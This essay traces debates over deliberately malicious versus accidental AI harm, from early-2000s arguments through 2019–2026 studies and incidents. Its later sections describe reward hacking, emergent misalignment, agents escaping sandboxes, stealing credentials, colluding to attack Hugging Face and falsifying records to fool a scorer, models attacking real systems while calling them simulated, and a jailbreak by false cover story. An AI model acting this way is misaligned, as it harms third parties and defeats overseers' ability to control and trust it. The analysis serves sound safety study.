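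Another commenter argued that a group able to steer an AI towards its own benefit would already have built a Friendly AI, at least for itself. He thought the group would more likely *believe* it had done this, be wrong, and die with everyone else. Someone replied that an AI that abandons 99% of humanity is hardly beneficial on the whole. That is right about the definition, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is Yudkowsky's old point that selfish builders who lack the skill will be among their own victims.

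Others suggested safeguards. One commenter proposed that a builder fix the AI's choices in advance, while still feeling generous, so that being corrupted by power later wouldn't change them, but acknowledged that a person alone with the code already has great power. Another thought the author had overlooked honest politicians because scoundrels are more memorable, and suggested giving control to a committee of people who had not sought power. The author replied that politicians behave as well as they do because of their incentives, and that a team trying to build a world-changing AI has, by definition, selected itself for seeking power. Such a team might hand the final decisions to someone else, but another commenter asked why its members would expect anyone else to decide better.

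These safeguards depend on outsiders who can see what the builders are doing and stop them. The author wanted someone to find out, before anyone tried to create unlimited power, whether any group could hold it safely. The author also thought SIAI's existing plans for training its programmers in rationality were far from adequate.

### Caplan and the "un-nice" governments

In his March 2016 reply to Yudkowsky, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but thought this was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs "have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice".

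Caplan found that premise plausible, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". But he found such AIs no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already existed. The thought of AIs taking over some of the work of nuclear politics made him slightly *less* worried, because human error and passion had played such a large part in it.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Caplan thought a machine obsessed with paperclips would be harmless even if it was more intelligent than people, would never become much more intelligent than people, or would exist only if a government made it deliberately. He didn't dispute that governments would do this, but he wanted to know why Caplan thought it was the only way to get a dangerous AI. Caplan did not answer under the post.

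A commenter named John noticed an apparent contradiction in Caplan's position. Caplan had agreed that a paperclip machine would seek resources and deceive its programmers without hating anyone, so a dangerous AI could apparently arise by accident, without a government's help. But Caplan had also rejected the idea that AIs would gain abilities very quickly. If he was right, a paperclip machine in a laboratory would stay weak enough to switch off, while a government's machine would have an army and a treasury behind it from the start. His position was consistent, but it depended on AIs gaining abilities slowly.

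His reassurance about governments is less convincing. A cruel government still needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders or work badly. Another commenter, Swami, observed that people are nice within their groups partly because they depend on one another, and that a superintelligent AI would not depend on people. A ruler who owned one could be free of that dependence too. Mark Bahner, also in the comments, was less afraid of such rulers because there were few un-nice governments and they tended to make themselves stupid by suppressing information. He may have been right, but such a government could still buy or steal an AI that others had invented.

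### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

By then a few academics had begun writing about deliberate harm. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) sorted dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and whether they became dangerous before or after deployment. The table gives one of his examples for each combination.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
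| On purpose | An army builds a robot soldier. | A hacker reverses a goal, so a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it. |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values. | The system mishears a spoken command. |
| Environment | Astronomers receive a complete AI in a signal from space. | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly. |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops aims of its own. | A system passes every test for years while it waits to take over. |

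Yampolskiy's category "on purpose" includes many people besides the original designer. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor could sabotage the software, and somebody could deliberately train it on unsafe data. Campaigners for machine rights might free a dangerous AI from a laboratory, believing that intelligent beings should be free. He also expected companies to sell AI off the shelf to customers who would "just add goals".

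Yampolskiy noted that most safety research dealt with poor design, and argued that deliberate malevolent design was the most important problem. Critics such as Loosemore said competent engineers would avoid the predicted accidents. Yampolskiy replied that their criticism does not apply to a system somebody has made dangerous on purpose. He was right, since even Loosemore's checking code would allow any harm the designers had asked for.

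Yampolskiy ranked malice first mainly because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault as well. The worst AI built to do harm must therefore be at least as bad as the worst one that does harm by accident. But the importance of a danger also depends on how likely it is. If an accident and a deliberate attack could each kill everyone, and the accident is ten times as likely, the accident deserves more attention. Yampolskiy did not estimate either probability.

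His examples also show how hard it can be to decide what counts as harmful. He imagined the Islamic State building an AI to enforce Sharia law and the West building one to enforce liberal democracy. Each side might consider the other's machine malevolent. He listed this example under mistakes, although both machines do what their builders intended.

He offered few defenses against people who would build malevolent AI on purpose. A benevolent superintelligence built early might stop later malevolent ones, but he thought this would very likely fail because a malevolent one might come first. He also wanted creating a malevolent AI to be a crime.

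### Who might do it, and why publish a paper about it

Yampolskiy returned to the subject with Federico Pistono, an independent researcher. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organizations that might deliberately create a malevolent AI. Militaries might want dominance, governments might want to control people or overthrow other governments, and corporations might want a monopoly. Hackers might want information, and criminals might want a machine to take the blame. The list also includes villains who want to rule the world, psychopaths who want to be famous, depressed people who want an AI to kill them, and doomsday cults.

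Only the cults on the list clearly want to kill everyone. Most of the others want something that requires other people to be alive, such as obedience, money or fame, so Yudkowsky's observation about villains mostly holds for this list. But nearly everyone on it could do great harm. Yampolskiy summarised the work for the World Economic Forum in June 2016, in *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, and ranked six possible outcomes from bad to worst. They included a total surveillance state and the enslavement of humanity, and only the last was extinction.

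Two groups on the list are surprising. People who deny that AI is risky might ignore precautions while trying to prove their point, and produce a dangerous system by accident. Unethical safety researchers might build a problematic AI to justify their funding. The first group doesn't want to hurt anybody, so it arguably belongs on a list of careless builders instead.

Pistono and Yampolskiy defended publishing their work by comparing AI with computer security, where researchers publish weaknesses as well as defences so that defenders learn what attackers may try. Pistono and Yampolskiy had found hundreds of papers on building safe AI and none on how someone might deliberately build malevolent AI. They said they had left out any detail that would help an attacker, unless it was already obvious or could be fixed quickly.

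That last condition matters because the comparison with security is imperfect. When a researcher finds a hole in a web browser, its maker can usually fix it and send the fix to every user. Nobody had a similar fix for a hostile AGI. Studying possible perpetrators is easier to justify, since knowing that a government or a criminal gang might want such a machine does little to help either build one. Yampolskiy estimated that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers worked full-time on how general AI systems might fail, and that very few of those studied malevolent AI.

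### Misuse, accident and structure

In 2018, Miles Brundage and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report about attacks that seemed possible with existing AI or with systems likely to appear within about five years. They discussed automated fraud and hacking, drone attacks, and propaganda aimed at individuals. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and some new ones possible, even without a hard takeoff or AGI.

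Reports like this one helped make "misuse" and "accident" the usual words for intended and unintended harm. The new words also changed whom people suspected of intending harm. In the arguments of the 2000s, the person who built the machine usually chose its goal too. "Misuse" suggests that somebody else built the tool, perhaps carefully and with good intentions, and that a customer or a thief then used it to harm people.

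This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that skill would filter out malicious people, because a user can rely on the builder's skill without learning it. If a company makes a machine that reliably does what people ask, the machine will work as well for malicious customers as for anyone else, unless the company has also taught it to refuse.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents left out a third category, which they called structure. People who investigate a disaster tend to look for a person who misused a system or a system that behaved in an unintended way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to also ask what had put people in a position where disaster was likely. A technology can change people's incentives so that sensible decisions by each side lead to a result neither wanted. For instance, if AI helped a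 country find its enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, both sides might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if all their systems worked perfectly.

The Overcoming Bias commenter's gradual slide into warring machines fits this category much better than it fits misuse or accident. So does Singer's worry that robots make wars easier to start. He counted more than 130 American drone strikes in Pakistan, over three times the number of manned bomber strikes in the opening round of the Kosovo war, and said they had prompted no debate in Congress. The officers intended the strikes, and the aircraft worked as directed, but the government no longer had to win the public's consent for a war that risked no American pilots.

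The structure category also covers a company that skips a safety test because its competitor skipped one. People should use the category carefully, because they could use it to excuse almost anyone, including this company, which was under pressure but still chose to skip the test.

### How many builders does it take?

Bostrom connected the motive for harm to the number of people able to act on it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general. He imagined humanity drawing inventions from an urn and asked what would happen if one of them let almost anyone destroy a city. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physics might have allowed people to make them at home. Most people would never use such a weapon. Bostrom called the few who would, even if it killed them, the "apocalyptic residual", and thought they would be enough to devastate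 civilisation.

The early debate about AI lacked a simple calculation of this kind. If each capable builder independently had a 0.1% chance of wanting mass harm, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that at least one of *n* builders wanted it would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The same reasoning gave 52% for seven events with a 10% chance each.

| Capable builders | Chance that at least one wants mass harm |
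|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

"Hardly anyone would want that" is true in every row but reassuring only in the first few. Malice is a remote possibility with three builders, but with 5,000, somebody almost certainly wants to cause mass harm. Even if better character made every builder half as likely to want this, the chance in the last row would fall only to about 92%.

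A hard takeoff could give another reason to dismiss malice, because if the first AI can stop all the others, only its builder's motives matter. If every builder is equally likely to win, the chance that the winner wants mass harm is 0.1%, whether there are three builders or 1,000. Yudkowsky's relative lack of concern about malice therefore fits his view of takeoff. Hibbard expected a slow takeoff with many surviving projects, and in that case the table is the better guide.

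The 0.1% figure may be far too high for the chance that a builder would use AI to kill everyone, and is surely too low for the chance that one would use it to harm an enemy. If one builder in five would use AI against an enemy, the chance that at least one of three builders would do so is 49%. Builders also influence each other, which can lower the combined risk. If 1,000 projects belonged to ten governments, and each government's projects shared its aims, there would be only ten independent chances and the risk would be about 1%. The risk also grows over time, because organisations change leaders. Three builders who each faced a fresh 0.1% chance every year would have a combined risk of about 9% after thirty years.

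Even rare malicious motives matter when many people have the means to act on them, but that doesn't make malice a greater danger than mistakes, which also become more likely as the number of builders grows. If each builder independently had a 1% chance of a catastrophic blunder, the chance of at least one would be about 3% with three builders and almost 100% with 1,000.

Someone who wants mass harm may also be unable to cause it. An attacker would have to give the machine the harmful goal, hide the plan from colleagues, and get past everyone trying to prevent it. If only one in a hundred people who want mass harm could do all this, the risk with 1,000 builders would fall from 63% to about 1%. Defenders might have their own AIs. A commenter under Caplan's post imagined an AI Interpol that would hunt down dangerous AIs, but Bahner replied that humans have no Interpol to protect squirrels.

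Berglas thought that once researchers came close to AI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the job. Fast chips, by contrast, require huge investments and extremely precise machinery, so he proposed a ban on making faster ones, modelled on controls on nuclear fuel. He also wanted to destroy existing processors if possible. He said a computer as powerful as a 1990 desktop machine would run nearly every useful program except games with elaborate graphics. He admitted that the ban might come too late, because computers that people already owned might be powerful enough for AI.

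## 2019 to 2026: harmful goals that nobody intended, in trained systems

In the debates of the 2000s, people usually pictured a programmer typing a goal into a machine. By 2017, researchers at the AI laboratory OpenAI were trying to avoid writing goals at all. Their *Learning from human preferences* (2017) warned that getting a complex goal "a bit wrong" could lead to dangerous behaviour. With DeepMind's safety team, they had developed an algorithm that worked out what people wanted by asking them which of two behaviours was better.

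Companies now build AI models in similar ways. They first train a network to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Then they show it examples of good answers and reward it when people or automatic graders rate its behavior highly. People who use the finished model give it written instructions, called a prompt. No single line of code specifies the goal, so careless goal design now means rewarding the wrong thing, choosing bad examples, or putting the model in a badly designed test.

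### The reversed sign of 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model by later standards, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People read four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each continuation a score *r*. The predicted chance of a person picking a continuation was e^r for that continuation divided by the sum of e^r for all four. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, give the first continuation about a 61% chance. The researchers then rewarded GPT-2 for writing text that scored highly and penalized it for drifting too far from the way it originally wrote.

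This two-part design is close to the one Hibbard proposed in 2004. It worked well for a simple goal. After 5,000 human choices, people preferred the trained model's happy continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time.

Training a model to summarise was harder. The researchers told the people judging the summaries to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, and the model learned to copy. When it summarised news articles, it took 98% of its sentences straight from the article. People still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, a judgement the researchers thought was wrong. Yudkowsky had argued in 2003 that giving an AI a chosen set of values would be very hard, and this turned out to be true of accurate goals but not of rough ones.

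The strangest failure came from a bug. Somebody reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, because it also reverses the penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the model earns points for drifting. But the same bug reversed the penalty's sign a second time, so the penalty still worked. The invented scores below show the difference.

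| Text | Rating | Drift | As intended (rating − drift) | Everything reversed (drift − rating) | With the bug (−rating − drift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −4 | 1 | −5 | 5 | **3** |

The researchers had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low. Because of the bug, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when it was continuing an innocent passage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

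The model hurt nobody, but the bug is hard to place in the old division between malice and mistakes. Nobody chose the reversed goal, so it was misspecified, yet a malicious programmer who wanted the worst-rated text could have written exactly the same code. The result was also nothing like the randomly chosen mind in SIAI's arguments. The reward model had already learned in detail what people found offensive, and the wrong sign turned that into a target. Learning people's wishes more accurately would not protect against this kind of mistake, because a system with the sign reversed would use the same knowledge to pursue what they don't want.

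A forum question, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, took the episode as a reason to worry about outcomes worse than extinction. That worry goes far beyond the evidence, since anyone who read a page of the output would have seen the fault. The researchers suggested letting anyone rating the text stop the training, as Toyota workers can halt an assembly line by pulling a cord. This would be enough for a model that only writes short passages, but it would help less with a machine that could do serious damage before anyone stopped it.

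### Bad examples that spread

The reversed sign affected only the behaviour the researchers were training. But in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model in one bad habit could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

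In the most informative comparison, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user explained that it was for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers, and the same was true of a model trained on secure code. So the change depended on whether the assistant appeared to be harming an unsuspecting user, and not on the security holes alone.

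These examples fit both "write insecure code" and "act like an assistant who wishes people harm", just as the training pictures in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example fit more than one rule. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum post, argues for a similar explanation, in which the model infers what role it is supposed to play. The post also describes 2025 work by Taylor and colleagues, who trained models to cheat at harmless tasks such as writing poetry. Those models then produced fantasies about establishing dictatorships.

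Betley's 20% comes from questions that the researchers chose partly for bringing out the effect. On a broader set, the rate was about 6%. Even the worst model gave mostly normal answers, and saying that AIs should enslave people is very different from trying to enslave them. But the experiment does show that a builder can unintentionally get hostile-sounding behaviour by training a model on a dataset whose only obvious fault is bad code.

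### Training that rewards cheating

Few developers would train a model on insecure code by accident, but many reward cheating without noticing. In "reward hacking", a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a model told to fix a program might instead alter the test that checks whether the program works.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, looked at the reasoning that models write down before they act. It concluded in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that the models knew their cheating was "not in line with user intentions" and cheated anyway. Loosemore's opponents had argued in 2013 that this could happen. Today's models cheat even though they are much more like his swarm relaxation systems than like the logical engines he criticised.

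In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what else a model might learn when it learns to cheat in training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive people and sabotage work, although nobody had rewarded it for doing either.

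Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made this worse, probably because cheating was still rewarded, so the model was learning to disobey as well as to cheat. The researchers could largely prevent the wider damage by telling the model, in effect, that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. It kept cheating but didn't become generally deceitful. This result closely resembles the one with the security class, and *Contextual role inference* treats it as the best evidence that the model is working out a role for itself.

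The hints were a weakness of the study, because developers don't normally teach their models how to cheat. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tried something closer to ordinary training. They took a model in the same size class as Claude Opus and trained it in 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were open to cheating. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had done less to prevent reward hacking.

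In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It did so even after describing those systems as real. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when it expected a grader to reward this. Before the training, the same model had never carried out an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the training caused the attacks.

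The damage was, however, narrower than the 2025 study might suggest. The model appeared to behave well when it detected no clear grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought rewards beyond its current task. But they noted that ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed the problem, so the model's good behaviour elsewhere is only modest reassurance. Outsiders will find the experiment hard to repeat because they don't have Anthropic's training environments.

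### Indifferent or hostile?

Safety researchers in the 2000s insisted that a flawed AI would be indifferent to people rather than hostile. *Creating Friendly AI* argued that resentment would not appear in source code on its own.

That was reasonable to say about source code, but training on human writing turned out to be a much easier way to put human hostility into a machine. Developers used this writing to make the machine useful, but it contains a great deal of resentment and many stories about evil robots. Aaronson had accepted that an AI might be "psychopathic" if someone programmed it to act like a human, and a language model more or less meets that condition. Further training on a few thousand bad examples was then enough to make GPT-4o sometimes sound like the film villains that both sides of the debate had considered ridiculous.

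Sounding like a villain may be a performance. The models that learned to cheat fit the older account better. The one that Qi and colleagues trained did harmful things when it predicted that they would raise its score and otherwise seemed harmless, much as the paperclip machine would leave people alone if it had no use for their atoms. The early claim still describes some failures well, but it is wrong as a general rule, because a careless builder can apparently produce either kind.

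Whether a machine is indifferent or hostile matters less to the victims than to anyone trying to prevent the harm. An indifferent machine should stop cheating once cheating is no longer rewarded, so its developers can look for the rewards that encourage it. A machine that has adopted a hostile role might do harm even when that brings no reward.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that uses a computer and tools on its own) a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

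The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

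Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this. The trouble began with impossible tasks, where the flaw in the program didn't allow an attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there.

The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags without fooling the scorer.

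OpenAI instead described the motive as an attempt to find the solutions online. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that agents most often gave the scorer as their reason, while some were looking for solutions or useful credentials. None of these reasons involves a wish to harm Hugging Face.

The agents knew they were doing something wrong. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one refused and called the activity malicious, according to a paraphrase of its reasoning in the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation*. About 7%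 of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified part of those records, apparently to fool the scorer. They rarely showed any sign of wanting to deceive a person.

The attack looks partly like what Omohundro predicted in 2008. Agents with the innocuous aim of passing a test acquired other people's computers and credentials because these were useful. He also predicted that a chess robot would resist being switched off, whereas some of these agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. But the organisers of the scheme looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose.

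### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

OpenAI blamed a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew other models away from their work. It also found a cause in its own training, where cheating had become more common over the runs that produced the main model in the attack. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it.

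The explanation is plausible, and the experiment by Qi and colleagues supports it, since their model attacked Hugging Face in a simulation of the incident. But all the direct evidence comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

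METR disclosed other limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to go through records too long for people to read in the time available. It described these AI assistants as often unreliable. It also admitted it had weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stood by its conclusions. One LessWrong commenter thought the terms were far too restrictive and wanted the kind of access that air-crash investigators have.

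OpenAI had weeks of warning before the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas Yudkowsky had feared that an AI would become powerful too suddenly for anyone to correct it. Agents were leaving each other notes in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the alarm to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI noticed the signs of it.

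Besides specifying the goal badly, people overlooked warnings and let powerful models work for long periods without checking that their tasks were possible. In 2003, Hibbard had worried about well-meaning institutions that neglect safety for "mildly selfish motives". OpenAI's report doesn't establish whether commercial pressure played any part.

### Anthropic's models and the simulation that wasn't

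On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes all four.

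| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept writing that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
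| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Stopped once it concluded that they were real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to think it was attacking a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence about whether the systems were real. When the evidence that they were real was stronger, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

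Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The Less Wrong post about building unFriendly AI "halfway on purpose" had described something similar in people, who can sincerely believe a convenient story about what they are doing. It is much less certain whether Mythos 5 believed its story. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that its statements differed from its internal state.

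Anthropic didn't find a single root cause either. Its training records contained examples of biased reasoning, but these didn't become more frequent as training went on. OpenAI, by contrast, had seen cheating increase. Reward hacking is therefore a better-supported explanation for the attack on Hugging Face than for these incidents. METR has agreed to investigate them too, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

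The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident in its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess the records of that incident as well.

All these incidents happened in security tests where the models were told to attack something, so a model that attacked the wrong computer went beyond its instructions but didn't decide to attack unprompted. The developers had also removed safeguards that their customers' versions have. The set-up makes a large difference. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions that it gives models in its products, the tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some trials. Anthropic reran a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic was cautious about those figures because the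 models always said first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's records give some reason to doubt this. On 8 May, during training, one of its agents could not open the linked files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into another system to reach the internet. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the site gave it no way to set. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time, and received a reward.

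## 2023 to 2026: AI built or directed to do harm on purpose

In April 2023, an anonymous YouTuber told an AI program to destroy humanity. Twenty years earlier, Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that few people want to do this. The YouTuber may have given the order without wanting it carried out.

### ChaosGPT

The program, ChaosGPT, was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, free software that lets a language model prompt itself. The user states a goal, and the model writes a plan, carries out a step, reads the result and decides what to do next. The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other GPT agents. Its maker gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) describes a demonstration in which the program ran in "continuous mode", which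 let it act without asking for approval, despite a warning that this mode was potentially dangerous.

The maker also told it to establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other agents to help with its research. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

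The program achieved nothing because it had no money, laboratory or helpers, and reading about a bomb does little to help anyone get one. GPT-3.5 was also poor at long plans. A more capable agent with the same instruction would still have needed weapons or access to other people's machines.

ChaosGPT shows that at least one person was willing to give an AI the goal of destroying humanity. It is much weaker evidence that anybody wants humanity dead, since people who want that don't usually publicize it in a video. The YouTuber pressed something like the button that Yudkowsky thought very few people would knowingly press, probably because it seemed unlikely to do anything. Participants in the early debate considered fanatics and builders who didn't mind humanity being replaced, but they paid little attention to people who would do it as a joke or to see what happened. Such people are harmless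 while the program is weak, but they may not notice when it becomes more capable.

ChaosGPT also makes one part of the 2003 argument look dated. Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI a chosen set of values was very hard, but ChaosGPT's user assigned it a goal in a few words. However, GPT-3.5 was only playing a part that its user had written, and it would have played a harmless one just as readily. An instruction like this is easy to replace, unlike a goal that stays with the machine whoever is using it.

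### Spies, criminals and armies

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

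Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the group posed as a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude therefore had a harmful task but, as far as anyone can tell, no harmful goal of its own.

If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which did not release the technical traces that would let outsiders test its attribution.

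Espionage harms its victims whatever the motive, but its goal is hard to classify as hostile or selfish, because a spy wants the information and may not care whether losing it hurts the owner.

Anthropic has since reported on many more groups. Malpedia's catalogue of malware research lists 37 group labels under the company's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. The count includes only groups that Anthropic caught and chose to label. It leaves out any that escaped notice or used another company's model, and it can't show whether misuse is growing faster than ordinary use.

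Criminals can also buy chatbots advertised as having no ethical limits. The best known, WormGPT, appeared on a hacking forum in 2023. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported that two later products sold under the same name were xAI's Grok and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, with instructions to ignore their safeguards. In November 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a version called WormGPT 4 on sale for $50 a month or $220 for life, less than a year's subscription to an ordinary chatbot cost at the time. The number of customers and the damage they do are hard to establish. The sellers are in the business of fraud and have good reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

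Armies go further and build machines designed to do harm. A panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A person usually still picks the target, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch. The US Department of Defense asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, though that sum also covers unarmed machines.

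These are the clearest examples of what Hibbard expected governments to do, and nobody involved regards them as an abuse. The engineers know the machine will kill people, their government has asked for it, and the law mostly permits it. But the machines are narrow. A drone that can follow a tank through smoke has no plans of its own and cannot improve itself, so it is the kind of system Yudkowsky told Hibbard he did not worry about.

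### Directing a model that somebody else built

Apart from the weapons, every case so far involves a general model that its makers meant to be useful and mostly harmless, so the people who intended harm did not need to build a harmful AI. The YouTuber used OpenAI's model, the spies used Anthropic's, and the sellers of WormGPT used models from xAI and Mistral.

In the early debate, people mostly asked who could build an AI meant to do harm. Far more people can get an account with a general model or download a copy. Suppose that a model has 100 million users and that one in a million would use it for mass harm if they could. That is 100 people, none of whom needs to know how the model works. Most of them, however, would lack something else the attack requires, such as a laboratory or a poorly defended target.

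The builder keeps some influence, though, because it can train a model to refuse, and companies now train theirs to decline a long list of requests. The GTG-1002 spies had to invent a cover story to get past these refusals. The story worked because security firms do ask for help breaking into their clients' systems, and the model couldn't check who was asking. A stricter model would have turned away the honest firms too. Refusals are weaker still when a company publishes the model itself, since anyone with a copy can train the refusals out of it.

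### Secret loyalties

Someone who wants an AI to serve them while other people are using it has to influence its training, because a prompt isn't enough. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson, who works at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

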